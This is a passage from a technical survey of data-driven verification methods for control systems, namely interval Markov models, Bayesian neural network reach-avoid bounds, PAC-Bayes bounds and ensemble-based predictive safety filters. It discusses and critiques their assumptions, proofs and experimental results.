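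The largest test used a nonlinear system, 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, and ran for 91.2 hours on an eight-core computer. That is 20 seconds per cell, compared with 0.3 seconds in the linear test. Most of the difference probably comes from the tenfold increase in data, since the computation needed to bound a Gaussian process over a cell grows with the square of the number of data points. More data can also loosen these bounds unless the program searches each cell more thoroughly.

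The undecided area in the nonlinear test grew when the team extended the time limit from one step to infinity, partly because the system might not leave some cells in one step. If the predictions from a cell partly overlap that cell, the interval for staying is [0, 1]. The adversary can then hold the system there forever, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is zero, even if every real run would leave after a few steps. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with Hamilton-Jacobi grids.

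### Intervals from counted samples

The motion of a drone in gusty wind is random, which violates Jackson and colleagues' assumptions. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, allow random disturbances with any distribution. But they assume that the dynamics are linear and known exactly, so only the noise is unknown.

Each action in the model has the centre of a cell as its target. From any state in the starting cell, the controller calculates the input that would take the system exactly to that point if there were no noise. The landing point then depends only on the noise, not on where in the cell the system started. The program adds recorded noise samples to the target point, counts how many land in each cell, and converts each count into a 99% confidence interval, much as in Parker's example.

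In the main test, a simulated drone with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting obstacles. The finite model divided the state space into 25,515 cells, with only about five divisions per variable, and had 9 to 24 million transitions. Working out the available actions took about 15 minutes, and each round of calculating the intervals and checking the model took between one and eight minutes. With 3,200 samples, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.75.

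Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary Markov decision process from the same samples, using the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. In simulated flights under strong turbulence, the controllers from this model succeeded much less often than predicted. The controllers from the interval model always succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

The theorem falls short of that guarantee in two ways. The 99% confidence applies to each interval separately, not to all of them at once. Badings and colleagues also treat a transition as impossible if no sample produced it. By their theorem, a cell that none of 3,200 samples reached could still be reached with probability 0.4%. If that cell contained an obstacle and the same risk recurred at all 64 steps, the total risk would exceed 20%.

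In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) no longer require known dynamics. They use recorded transitions and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a system has one state variable, cells 0.2 wide and a Lipschitz constant of 2. If a recorded transition started in the middle of a cell, every other state in that cell is within 0.1 of the starting point. With the same action and noise, the system would therefore have landed within 0.2 of the recorded next state from anywhere in the cell. The program draws an interval extending 0.2 to either side of each recorded next state. To bound the probability of reaching a target cell, it counts the intervals that lie entirely inside the cell for the lower bound and those that touch it for the upper bound.

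In this example, the drawn intervals are 0.4 wide, so none fits inside a cell and every lower bound is zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes the zeros in such models to this widening. The method can still give useful guarantees, because small upper bounds on the dangerous cells limit the probability that the adversary can assign to them.

### One state variable at a time

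The number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of cells, so memory often runs out first. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory use by estimating the transitions of each state variable separately. One simulated example is a robot that moves in two dimensions. It has two position and two velocity variables, each divided into 30 cells, which gives 810,000 cells in all. An ordinary ("flat") interval model may need 810,000 intervals for each starting cell and action. The factored model needs four lists of about 30 and multiplies their entries to get the probability of a combined transition. Measured memory use fell from 80 gigabytes to 3.4, a smaller saving than these counts suggest, because both programs skip empty entries.

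Factoring also makes the intervals narrower. To have all intervals hold at once with 95% confidence, the team uses the union bound to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Factoring leaves fewer intervals, so each gets a larger share and can be narrower for the same amount of data. The table gives the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal with 1,000 and with 25,000 samples for each combination of cell and action.

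| System | State variables | Cells | Flat model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 35% → 89% | 49% → 91% |
| Unicycle with obstacle | 3 | 125,000 | 0.1% → 86% | 27% → 92% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | out of memory | 50% → 87% |

Building the largest factored model took 2.3 hours on a personal computer with 18 gigabytes of memory. The multiplication is valid only if the noise acts independently on each state variable. A gust that changes a drone's position and velocity in the same step would violate this assumption.

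The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. The planar robot has nine actions, so even 1,000 samples per combination add up to 7.3 billion transitions, which a real robot would need about 230 years to record at one per second. In practice the data have to come from a simulator, so the guarantee applies to the simulator.

Unlike Badings and colleagues in 2021, the team never treats an unobserved transition as impossible. This closes one of the gaps above, but it makes some formulas over unlimited time pointless to check. For example, if the model allows even a tiny chance of leaving a region at every step, it cannot be used to guarantee that the system will stay there forever.

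Engineers who wanted to try such methods had to write much of the software themselves. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for building these models from data, and its developers know of no earlier general-purpose tool that does this.

### Deep kernels and the limit on dimension

A regression model needs far fewer samples than counting does, because each data point also gives information about neighbouring cells. An ordinary Gaussian process still needs a lot of data when there are many state variables. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) addresses this with a deep kernel, in which a neural network transforms the state into features and an ordinary kernel compares them. On a system whose motion repeats in a wave pattern, an ordinary kernel linked only nearby states. The deep kernel learned the pattern and made more accurate, less uncertain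 predictions from the same 100 data points, although its network had already been trained on 1,000 others.

Reed and colleagues compute the transition intervals from the predicted Gaussian distribution of the next state, which combines the noise with the uncertainty about the dynamics. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability, under this distribution, of moving from a point in the starting cell to the target cell. They built interval models this way for systems with up to five state variables.

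Their guarantee assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process with the learned kernel. The second assumption is hard to defend when a network has shaped the kernel to fit data. Reed and colleagues warn that a poorly trained kernel may understate the uncertainty, which would make the intervals too narrow. They chose this hybrid because nobody could formally bound the learning error of an ordinary neural network.

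Nazeri and colleagues say that systems with four state variables were previously intractable for data-driven verification with finite models. Reed and colleagues had already handled five, so the claim holds only for methods that do not make a Gaussian process assumption. The number of variables a method can handle thus depends on what the engineer is willing to assume. It is about four with a known Lipschitz constant and independent noise, five with a trusted deep kernel, and six with known linear dynamics. A full quadrotor model has twelve variables, and dividing each into only five intervals, as coarse as Badings and colleagues' grid, would produce about 244 million cells.

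## Lower bounds on safety for Bayesian neural network dynamics

Reed and colleagues still needed a Gaussian process, but an engineer can also start from a Bayesian neural network. The network's safety can be measured as the probability that weights drawn from its posterior, the distribution over weights after training, lead to safe behaviour. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) calculated a lower bound on this probability for whole runs. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) added further ways to design a controller using the bound and tested how the choice of posterior affects it.

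### Working backwards from the target

In a reach-avoid problem, the system has to enter a target region within N steps and stay out of unsafe states until then. The model predicts the next state as f(x, u) plus Gaussian noise, where f is the network and its weights follow the posterior. The calculation starts at the last step, where states in the target have value 1 and all others have value 0. For earlier steps,

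V_k(x) = 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states, and otherwise the average of V_{k+1} at the next state

The average is over both the posterior and the noise, and V₀ is the probability of success. This average has no exact formula for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells, as Jackson and colleagues did, and give each cell a number K that is no higher than V at any state inside it.

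To update a cell, the program takes as its threshold v the highest K among nearby cells at the next step. It then searches for weights with which the network sends every state in the cell to cells where K is at least v. This has to hold for all noise up to a limit that each state variable respects with probability 0.99. With n state variables, the cell's new value is

K = v × 0.99ⁿ × (posterior probability of the weights found)

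Suppose there are four state variables, so the noise factor is 0.96, and the weights found have probability 0.9. A cell next to the target gets 1 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86. A cell one step further back gets 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.75.

The result is a sound lower bound because every approximation lowers it. The program assigns exactly v to the weights it found, even if they lead somewhere better, and counts all other weights and all larger noise as failures. If K is a valid bound at one step, it is therefore also valid at the step before. But the noise factor compounds with each step, so the bound for a cell ten steps from the target is at most 0.67, even if the posterior has no uncertainty.

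### Passing intervals through the network

To find suitable weights, the program draws a set of weights from the posterior and puts a box around it by giving each weight an interval. Interval propagation then bounds the outputs of all networks in the box. For example, suppose a neuron has an input in [1, 2], a weight in [0.4, 0.6] and a bias in [−0.1, 0.1]. Before activation, its lowest possible output is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3 and its highest is 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If weights or inputs can be negative, the program takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints. It can apply an increasing activation function directly to the endpoints, so a sigmoid turns [0.3, 1.3] into [0.57, 0.79], which becomes an input interval for the next layer.

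The program accepts the box if the final intervals, widened by the noise limit, touch only cells where K is at least v. Accepted boxes must not overlap, because adding their probabilities would otherwise count some weights twice. Checking a box takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions.

The intervals are quick to compute because they leave out the relationships between neurons. If two neurons always produce the same value in [0.57, 0.79], their difference is zero, but interval propagation gives [−0.21, 0.21]. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this error grows with depth, since the intervals at each layer allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce.

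### Why a box contains so little probability

If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. The table applies this to a network with 1,000 weights. For the neuron above, the original intervals are assumed to extend two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

| Half-width in standard deviations | Probability for one weight | Probability for 1,000 weights together | Neuron's output |
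|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | 6 in 10²¹ | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 7% | 0.2 to 1.45 |
| 4 | 99.994% | 94% | 0.1 to 1.6 |

A box that contains all 1,000 weights with 95% probability must extend slightly more than four standard deviations either side of each weight's mean. Adding more small boxes does not help, since even a billion boxes that extend only two standard deviations would together contain almost none of the probability. The boxes therefore have to be wide, which widens the output intervals and makes them more likely to touch an unsafe cell.

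In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) criticise using one box size for every case. Their program enlarges each box in steps until the safety check fails and keeps the last box that passed. A second version uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that do not threaten safety. On image classifiers, the bounds were up to 40% tighter than those from fixed-size boxes.

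A posterior can also be a list of sampled networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the algorithm behind most of the 2023 tests, produces such a list, with 500 networks for two of the obstacle courses and 250 for the third. Each network has fixed weights, so the program can check it without a box and use the share that pass as the probability. This avoids the problem in the table, but the bound is exact only for the list. Even if the 500 networks were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would leave a margin of error of about 0.06 at 95% confidence for each cell and step. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses sampled networks this way and guarantees the accuracy of its estimates in advance, but only for single predictions.

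### Certified bounds and simulated success

The 2021 results in the table are for a simulated car, a hovercraft and a puck that slides in a plane, each with three to five state variables. The 2023 tests used only the puck, on three obstacle courses. All the networks in the table have one hidden layer, and the 2023 networks have 554 weights and biases in total. The arrows show the change from a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to one designed to maximise the bound.

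| System | Hidden neurons | Simulated success | Average certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open field (2021) | 64 | 74% → 99% | 44% → 96% |
| Car, zigzag course (2021) | 64 | 100% → 100% | 79% → 86% |
| Hovercraft, open space (2021) | 64 | 100% → 100% | 67% → 97% |
| Puck, one obstacle (2023) | 50 | 79% → 94% | 21% → 79% |
| Puck, three obstacles (2023) | 50 | 81% → 94% | 19% → 60% |
| Puck, zigzag course (2023) | 50 | 82% → 100% | 19% → 71% |

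The 2021 averages cover only cells close to the target, while the 2023 averages cover all cells. On the 2023 zigzag course, the program certified only 19% of the cells for the trained controller, and the rest had a bound of zero. With the redesigned controller, it certified 91%. The program designed this controller by trying 100 actions in each cell and keeping the one with the highest bound. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues instead trained a neural controller by gradient descent on the bound, which is possible because the bound is differentiable.

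The redesign also raised the success rate in simulation. Wicker and colleagues explain that ordinary training had only penalized passing through an obstacle, and a shorter route could outweigh that penalty. In the 2021 tests, however, the simulated runs came from the learned network itself, so they show how tight the bound is for that network but don't test how well the network predicts the vehicle's motion.

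Some of the averages are also higher than the published formula seems to allow. With four state variables, the noise factor limits the bound to 0.96 in every cell outside the target. On the course with one obstacle, the redesigned controller's bound averaged 0.789 over all cells and was non-zero in 80.8% of them, which gives an average of 0.98 over the non-zero cells. Cells in the target count as 1, but they would have to make up about 40% of the non-zero cells to explain this. Otherwise, the software must have handled the noise differently.

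Training the model and the first controller took about 10 minutes. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and designing the new controller took eight hours. As with the other grid methods, certifying whole runs is feasible only for systems with few state variables. The results with many more variables, including a simulated robot car with 23 and a puck extended to 48 dimensions, cover a single step. For the car, the method certified only that the next action would not move it away from the target.

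Deeper networks had looser bounds. With 12 neurons per layer, the average lower bound fell from 0.81 for one hidden layer to 0.76 for two and 0.62 for three. Drawing more posterior samples raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but made the run 1.5 times as long. Much of the drop therefore came from searching too few weights rather than from depth alone.

### Tighter intervals and methods without a grid

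Recent verification tools replace intervals with tighter bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) compares several methods and calls interval propagation the fastest and loosest. The tightest in its comparison, α-CROWN, bounds each neuron by linear functions and adjusts their slopes by gradient descent. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies linear bounds to whole trajectories. Its calculation is parallel and differentiable, so engineers can use it both during and after training of a model or controller. These tools are mainly for networks with fixed weights. When the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs, the output contains products of unknown weights, and Batten and colleagues note that the exact methods for ordinary networks then can't be used directly.

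Other researchers replace the backward recursion with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states, and its expected value must keep falling until the system reaches the target. The probability that the system enters an unsafe state before reaching the target is then at most 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least a 95% chance of success. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural network to be such a certificate, and *VeRecycle* (2025) describes neural certificates, refined with counterexamples, as the state of the art. An engineer who starts from a Bayesian neural network would still have to include its weight uncertainty in the stochastic system that the certificate covers.

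*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) instead propagates a set of probability distributions forwards in time through the dynamics and bounds how far the true distribution can be from the calculated one. Its tests include neural network dynamics with several hidden layers. If the dynamics bring states closer together, the bound settles at a fixed value rather than growing with the number of steps.

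### A posterior that is confidently wrong

A tighter calculation does not help if the posterior gives high probability to networks that mispredict the real system, and an overconfident posterior makes certification easier. Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior. On the course with one obstacle, variational inference gave 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty, and the average bound for the trained controller was 0.40 instead of 0.21. They attribute this to the known tendency of variational inference to underestimate uncertainty. The two models had different trained controllers, which may explain part of the gap. The gap almost disappeared after the redesign.

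In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026) certified image classifiers with about 51,000 weights or more, and their best method reached average bounds of 72% to 91%. But they set the standard deviation of every weight to 0.00001 by hand. This makes the distributions so extremely narrow that weights can vary by several standard deviations within a box and still barely change the output. They say they were studying how to combine certificates from several models, not whether the posterior was calibrated.

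Wicker and colleagues argue that verifying a controller against one's beliefs about the system makes sense, but that flawed beliefs can make the certified probability differ from the true one. They acknowledge that the uncertainty estimates for two of their simulated robots showed no interpretable pattern and might be poorly calibrated. They expect approximations of the posterior to improve as computing budgets grow. Better approximations would not be enough if the network or the noise model is too rigid to represent the real system.

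Even an accurate posterior would leave another problem. Following common practice, the method draws new weights at every step of a run, although the real system keeps the same dynamics throughout. Suppose a robot needs three steps to reach its target, with a wall three metres away on each side. A constant crosswind pushes it one metre sideways per step, and the posterior gives the two wind directions equal probability. The robot is certain to hit a wall on the third step. But if the model draws the direction again at each step, the robot hits a wall only when all three draws agree, so the calculated probability of success is 75%. Jackson and colleagues' bound covers this case because their adversary can choose the same error at every step.

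### Linking the posterior to the system

PAC-Bayes theory gives one way to connect a distribution over networks to real data. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that its "posterior" can be any distribution chosen after seeing the data, so a poor approximation does not invalidate the bound. The prior, however, must not depend on the data. A common version, which *PAC-DP* (2026) uses to train robot controllers, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

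kl(r̂, r) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

Here Q is the posterior, P is the prior and m is the number of independent examples. KL measures how much Q differs from P, and kl is the same measure applied to two error rates. r̂ is how often networks drawn from Q make a large error on the recorded examples, and r is how often they would do so on new ones.

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 recorded transitions, r̂ is 1%, and KL is 500, or roughly one unit for each weight in the 2023 networks. With δ = 5%, the true error rate is at most 7.9%. This bound would hold for the real system, but it is too weak for long runs. Even if the 7.9% bound applied at every step, the union bound would allow a large error in up to 79% of ten-step runs.

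PAC-Bayes theory can also cover controllers directly. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) bounds the expected cost of a controller drawn from a distribution, without knowing the distribution that generated the data. Most PAC-Bayes theorems require a maximum loss, but according to the paper, capping a control cost makes it insensitive near the cap, where the worst behaviour occurs.

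For a dynamics model, the new examples must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Successive states of one run are not independent, and a controller redesigned to maximise the bound will visit different states from the one that collected the data. An engineer could check the network's predictions against new runs of the redesigned controller, but she would have to make those runs before she had the guarantee.

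## Neural network ensembles with a predictive safety filter

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves its controller by trying actions and observing the rewards. It therefore has to run the controller on the machine before anyone knows whether the controller is safe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) present UPSi, a safety filter for this training period. Before each action, UPSi uses an ensemble as its dynamics model to plan several steps ahead and check that the system can stay within its limits. The largest test used a simulated drone with twelve state variables, far more than grid methods can handle.

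### Why reinforcement learning uses ensembles

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, which are slow on a real machine and can damage it. Model-based reinforcement learning replaces most real trials with simulated runs in a learned dynamics model. In the UPSi pendulum test, for example, the program started 400 simulated runs for every real step.

The model has to work with little data at first and a lot later. A single network that predicts only one value tends to overfit the small initial data set. A Gaussian process handles small data sets well but becomes slow as they grow. The drone test started with 65,536 recorded transitions, for which the kernel matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. An ensemble can use that much data, and the disagreement among its networks provides an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

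To simulate a run, most programs pick one network at random at each step, which turns the networks' disagreement into extra noise. Suppose the state is a random walk with a noise variance of 0.01 per step, and the disagreement adds another 0.01. After 100 steps, the true standard deviation is 1.0, but the simulated one is about 1.4. The position paper *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht et al.) shows such an overestimate for a random walk and recommends estimating the noise and the disagreement separately and simulating only the noise. UPSi does this.

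### Recalibration

An ensemble's predicted probabilities can also be wrong. For example, its 90% intervals might contain only 70% of the next states in held-out data. Recalibration replaces them with the model's intervals at the nominal level that does contain 90% of those states. If the errors are Gaussian and the model underestimates every standard deviation by the same factor, that level is about 99.1%, and the intervals widen from ±1.64 to ±2.61 predicted standard deviations.

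In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) added recalibration to existing algorithms. Their program sets aside some of the recorded transitions, compares the nominal confidence levels with the observed frequencies, and fits a curve that converts one into the other, repeating this as new data arrive. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated ensemble needed half as much data as the leading earlier method. In a test with sales data from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, recalibration reduced the total of wasted and out-of-stock items from 20,506 to 16,793, or by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%.

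These experiments measured only performance, and Malik and colleagues mention safety as a possible extension, where a miscalibrated interval could lead a planner into a failure state. Recalibration also corrects predicted probabilities only on average, so a model that predicts the same collision risk for every action can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to a safety filter.

### Planning with a margin

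UPSi builds on model predictive control, in which the controller replans after every action. Each plan is the sequence of actions with the best predicted performance among those that keep every predicted state within the limits. Engineers use model predictive control for robots, chemical reactors, buildings and power electronics.

Because predictions contain errors, a system following a plan that runs up to a limit may cross it. Constraint tightening keeps the plan away from the limit by a margin as wide as the possible prediction error. The planned path and the margin around it form a tube. As long as the true state stays inside the tube, it stays within the limits.

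The margin usually has to grow along the plan because prediction errors accumulate. An example is the earlier scalar system x' = 1.2x + 0.6u, with a disturbance of at most 0.1 per step and the constraint that x must stay between −1 and 1.

| Steps ahead | Margin without feedback | Margin with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.25 |

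Without feedback, a plan of seven or more steps is impossible, because the margin is wider than the distance from the centre to the limit. The planner can avoid this by accounting for the controller's corrections to later deviations. If the state is e above the plan, the controller subtracts e from the planned action. The next deviation is then 1.2e − 0.6e = 0.6e plus a new disturbance, so the margin never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The planner must leave 0.25 of the action range free for these corrections.

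A plan can also be safe for ten steps and end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Scampicchio and colleagues note that engineers commonly prevent this by designing a terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Every plan must end in this set. In the example, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would work. With the action u = −x, a state of 0.5 moves to at most 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

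A predictive safety filter uses the same calculation with a different objective. It looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learning algorithm proposes, instead of minimising a cost function. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged. The filter plans only from the current state and needs no table of the whole safe set, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

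### How UPSi uses the ensemble

UPSi combines the predictions of five networks into one mean, giving more weight to networks that estimate less noise. It also calculates a noise variance Σ̄ from the networks' noise estimates and a disagreement variance from the spread of their means.

Only the noise variance widens the tube. If P is the covariance of the state's deviation from the plan, then one step later it is

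P' = F P Fᵀ + Σ̄

where F describes how feedback and the dynamics together stretch or shrink a small deviation. The tube extends √ε standard deviations from the planned state in every direction, where ε limits the size of the noise. A further term widens the tube to allow for the error of treating the dynamics as linear near the plan.

UPSi limits the disagreement through a separate constraint. For each planned state and action, it divides the noise variance by the sum of the noise and disagreement variances, then averages this ratio over the state variables. States and actions whose average is at least a threshold ξ form the certain set, and the plan must stay inside this set just as it must avoid obstacles. In the earlier example of two networks that predict 11.9 and 12.1 metres per second, the noise and the disagreement each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is therefore 0.5,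 below the threshold of 0.9 that Frauenknecht and colleagues used for the pendulum and the drone. To meet that threshold, the disagreement would need a standard deviation of at most 0.033, a third of the noise's.

Averaging over the state variables can hide a serious problem in one of them. If the networks agree perfectly on eleven of the drone's twelve variables but disagree wildly about its roll angle, the average agreement is still 11/12, or about 0.92. The plan would pass even though the networks could not reliably predict whether the drone would tip over.

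Training starts with data from a controller that the engineer already knows to be safe. As the learning algorithm collects data near the edge of the certain set, the networks' predictions should agree over a larger region, and the filter then permits more actions. UPSi also enlarges the terminal set with states from which earlier plans succeeded.

### When the filter finds no plan

When the optimiser cannot satisfy all the constraints, UPSi follows the rest of its last successful plan until it finds a new one. The drone plans nine steps ahead, so it has eight fallback actions.

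UPSi adapts this scheme from a 2018 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger, in which a safe controller takes over once the old plan runs out. Frauenknecht and colleagues could not rely on such a controller because it might not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set. Their program instead applies the learning algorithm's action unfiltered, so the drone has no protection after eight consecutive failures.

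### Two theorems with a gap

The first theorem states that the tube contains every state the system can reach. It assumes that, within the certain set, the networks do not underestimate the noise and their combined mean equals the true mean. It also requires known limits on how quickly the slope of the dynamics and the noise change from state to state. The theorem therefore assumes that the networks have no systematic error wherever they agree closely enough, rather than deriving an error bound from their disagreement.

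Even under these assumptions, the theorem is incorrect. It covers the worst case, in which the disturbance can push in the same direction at every step, but the formula for P' adds variances, which is appropriate for independent random noise that partly cancels. In the scalar example with feedback, two pushes of 0.1 in the same direction move the state 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.16 away from the plan, but the formula gives a margin of √(0.06² + 0.1²), or 0.117. Over many steps the deviation can approach 0.25, twice the formula's margin of 0.125.

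Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the first theorem by simulating a cart with a hinged pole 100,000 times, and every trajectory stayed inside the tube. However, they drew the noise at random, and such noise almost never pushes at full strength in the same direction for many steps. The test supports the tube as a description of likely behaviour, but it could easily miss the error in the worst case. It also used a very accurate model and known values for the limits in the theorem.

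The second theorem, in the paper's supplement, states that if a safe plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step, and the system will never leave its limits. The theorem needs further assumptions, including that the certain set never shrinks as data arrive. Its proof has a similar gap. The proof assumes that each new tube is no wider than the old one at the same moment, and concludes that the new tube lies inside the old one. But the new tube starts from the measured state, so its centre may have moved. In the example, a push of 0.1 moves the centre for the following step by 0.06, so the new tube reaches 0.16 from the original plan, outside the old margin of 0.117. An old plan that barely fitted within the limits may therefore no longer be valid.

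### Tests on a pendulum, a cart and a drone

The version that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested during training makes several simplifications. It ignores the linearisation error and uses no feedback within the plan. It checks the certainty threshold only along the planned path, not throughout the tube. It allows constraint violations at a high penalty, and it estimates the terminal set with a heuristic that an engineer has to check by hand. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. In their abstract for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, they also state that they evaluated UPSi "under practical simplifications".

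All three tasks were simulated. The pendulum had to swing upright without entering part of the left side. The cart had to reach a point one metre away while its pole stayed within a permitted range of angles. The drone had to climb from half a metre to one metre without rolling or pitching more than 10 degrees. The team compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter by Gronauer and colleagues, and with two learning algorithms without a filter.

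UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC on all three tasks, and the difference was larger for the cart and the drone. Its returns (total rewards) were similar to those of all the other methods. The paper shows both results as curves without totals, but it gives figures for how the filters operated. The ranges in the table cover repeated training runs.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
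|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Computing time, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

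UPSi changed more actions than XMPSC and still found valid plans more often. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that this explains its lower number of violations. Frequent changes need not hurt performance, because the filter picks the closest action it can find to the original, and many changes may be small.

The computing times rule out most practical uses for now. The pendulum filter could run up to 25 times a second, but ten seconds per action is too slow for a flying drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues name the slow optimisation as the main limitation and leave hardware tests to future work. Comparing the computing times with those of XMPSC is unreliable because the two filters use different solvers.

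The width of the tube was a tuning parameter. For the drone, the tube contained only 40% of the predicted probability at each step, a low figure because it counts only outcomes in which all twelve variables lie inside at once. For the roll angle alone, the tube extended 3.2 standard deviations either side of the plan, which would cover 99.9% of a Gaussian distribution. The pendulum's tube was narrower, at 1.55 standard deviations, which would cover 88% for a single variable.

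Frauenknecht and colleagues found these settings by grid search, repeating the training with many combinations and keeping the best. Doing this on a real machine would risk the failures that the filter is supposed to prevent, so an engineer would have to tune the filter in a simulator and hope that the settings carried over.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Networks can agree and all be wrong, especially far from the data. Suppose a drone's thrust rises in proportion to the command up to 70% and then levels off because the battery cannot supply more current. If all the training data lie below 70%, each of the five networks may extend the straight line to full power. Their predictions of the acceleration there might differ by only 0.02 m/s², while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The ratio is then 0.96, which passes the threshold even if every network overestimates the acceleration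 by 1.5 m/s². Training each network on a different resample of the data does not help, because no resample contains commands above 70%.

Small errors inside the certain set can also add up. With ξ = 0.9 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, UPSi accepts a disagreement of 0.033. If the combined mean is wrong by that amount in the same direction at every step, and deviations neither grow nor shrink, the error after ten steps is 0.33. With the pendulum settings, the tube would allow 1.55 × 0.1 × √10 = 0.49, so this error would use up two thirds of the margin before any noise.

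A safety proof needs the true next state to lie inside the set that the model predicts. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states this condition explicitly and shows that safety follows when every state in the predicted set is safe. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, use the same condition and call a model that meets it calibrated, although the condition is much stronger than the average agreement that recalibration provides. Their algorithm had no safety violations during training on simulated tasks with two to four state variables, while earlier methods that learn from failures needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. But Luo and Ma do not claim an end-to-end formal guarantee, partly because worst-case guarantees for a neural network's uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain.

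UPSi's approach relies on the argument that a planner does not need a model that is accurate everywhere. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue that assuming uniform accuracy is a fallacy that fails when a model extrapolates, and they propose identifying where the model can be trusted. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* supports this with a bound on how far a model can overestimate a controller's return. The bound depends on the length of the simulated runs and on the model's worst error in the region where the algorithm uses it. Shorter runs reduce the overestimate but make the controller short-sighted. Restricting the region also reduces the overestimate, without making the controller short-sighted.

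For this to work, the disagreement has to rise before the error becomes dangerous. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose errors and disagreement are both low near the training data and high away from it. They say disagreement is a good indicator of error "assuming sufficient model capacity", meaning that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real system. In the thrust example, the networks may be flexible enough and still fail, because nothing in the data shows that the thrust levels off. This failure is less likely to cause harm if the learning algorithm approaches 70% gradually and collects data just beyond it. But UPSi has no separate check on the distance to the data, so only the disagreement can stop the algorithm from going straight to full power.

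The position paper's simulation method also accounts for small errors that accumulate. It adds up a measure of uncertainty along each run and ends the run when the total passes a second threshold. UPSi checks each step separately and does not limit the total.

Another of the group's methods, Dyna-SAuR, avoids the slow optimisation by training a second neural network as the filter. This network learns in simulated runs to avoid both failures and regions of high disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of violations, but it provides no rigorous guarantee. Both filters use measured physical states, such as angles and speeds. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues point out in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that researchers know much less about how ensemble disagreement behaves in models that predict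 from camera images.

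## Conformal prediction combined with reachability

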